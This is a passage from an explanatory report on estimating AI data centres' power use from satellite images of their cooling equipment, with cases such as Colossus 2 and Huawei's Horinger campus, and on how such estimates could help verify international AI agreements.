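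In both places, much of the argument was about what the law required rather than how many turbines were running. Evidence that a plant is running may not settle much if the parties to an agreement haven't decided in advance what follows from it. Southaven also shows the gap between generation and consumption on a small scale, because the gas burns in Mississippi but the electricity is used in Tennessee. An analyst who compared Tennessee's generation with its official statistics would miss the plant that supplies Colossus 2.

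### Measuring the data centre instead

An analyst can avoid the gap between generation and consumption by observing the load itself. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat on site, so its cooling capacity has to roughly match its power supply. The electrical load can be estimated from this heat without assuming an efficiency, whereas estimating a power plant's output from its waste heat requires that assumption.

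Epoch AI uses this to estimate the power of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers buy satellite images with pixels 30 cm wide or smaller, identify the type of cooling, and count the units and their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

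IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the computing hardware can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole facility's power capacity divided by its IT power. By default, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so a site with 500 MW of IT power has a total capacity of 600 MW if one of those companies runs it and 700 MW otherwise.

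At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

Agreement is not usually this close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has exact figures for only two sites, and the model matched both almost perfectly. At sites where it could be compared only with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But the researchers had tuned the model on these comparisons, so its errors would probably be larger at new sites. A separate analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so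 if the estimate is 1 GW, the true value would usually be between 0.7 and 1.4 GW.

In gigawatts, that error is about as large as the typical plume error at a 2 GW power plant. Unlike the plume error, it is smaller for smaller data centres. For a 100 MW site, a factor of 1.4 is an error of up to about 40 MW, whether the country generates 25 TWh a year or 10,000 TWh.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a mistake that produced a plausible number would be harder to catch. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they compared figures from six sources, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.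 An analyst studying a secretive country would have fewer sources to compare.

The method doesn't work for some buildings. The standard Amazon data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

A site also has to be found before it can be measured. Epoch AI mostly learns of data centres from news, company announcements, permits and other databases, and then looks for them in images. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller or less publicised sites rather than secret ones.

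Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, not how much it is using. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports an analysis of satellite images that found only 350 MW of cooling at a site supposedly running at 1 GW. Too little cooling is strong evidence against a claimed load, because chips without cooling soon overheat. Cooling in excess of the claimed load would be weaker evidence that the site uses more power than claimed, since operators often install cooling before the chips.

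By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 946 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 and average use of 60 to 80%, it would draw about 680 to 1,060 MW. That range is much closer to the 590 MW implied by the inventory of Southaven turbines than to the 2.4 GW implied by the satellite estimate of their emissions. The 590 MW figure is for April to July, when the site was still growing.

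### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI has also applied the method in China, where permits and company statements are harder to get. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof and another had no visible cooling, so the researchers concluded that the zone probably held no powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, for which the model estimated 286 MW of IT power.

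The researchers looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around the fans to tell which buildings were running. The ghosts appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade is in a different place in each. By November 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists only 170 MW of IT power for those three buildings, and 216 MW for all four once the last one opens. The 216 MW figure is 76% of 286 MW, and 76% is the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, so the published estimate depends partly on Chinese reporting. An estimate from images alone would be about 224 MW for the three buildings.

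Neither source gives a margin of error for the power estimate of 170 MW. If it were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure would be between about 120 and 240 MW. The uncertainty is larger for computing capacity, because the researchers also have to infer which chips the site uses. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

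With the same assumptions as for Colossus 2, the site would use between 1.1 and 1.7 TWh a year, or roughly 0.01% of China's electricity, which is too little for any estimate of national generation to detect. The images show that builders began clearing the land in October 2023, 20 months before the first building started operating, whereas a power plant's output would not rise until the data centre was running.

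### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring power consumption. In their analysis, power monitoring means searching utility records for customers whose demand is high and steady day and night. Using satellites to add up power plants' output would be a different measure, closer to the surveillance of grids and off-grid generators that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests.

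Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that it is hard to hide the huge chillers that keep a large data centre's billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. It also argues that energy monitoring could work because energy use is fairly directly proportional to the amount of computing.

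Others give satellites a supporting role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as one of several methods, useful because permits and company publications can't be relied on alone. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think satellite and aerial images could help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. If an agreement required states to declare each power plant's output, satellite estimates for individual plants could be used in the same way, because inspectors could visit the plants where the estimate didn't match the declaration.

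Koopmanschap and Barten are the most doubtful about detecting hidden sites. Their threshold of 10 MW for reliable detection by satellite comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They think actively concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although those at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

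Steady demand doesn't identify a data centre either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, most of which presumably have nothing to do with frontier AI. The United States alone also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A 10 MW customer would be harder to identify than a gigawatt one, which few other sites would resemble.

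At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the sites that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide would draw roughly 13 to 130 MW. Even if a single 2 GW power plant supplied the largest site, the plant's capacity factor would rise by only 0.065, less than half the typical error. Generation estimates are therefore least useful for detecting the sites most likely to escape a direct search.

Timing adds to the difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement succeeds in tracking every new chip, inspectors need to search for hidden sites only when it takes effect. A hidden data centre would already be running by then, so the output of its power plants might not rise afterwards.

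The same amount of computing also needs less electricity every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, computing that takes 1 GW today would take about 100 MW in five years, which is a third of the typical error at a single 2 GW plant.
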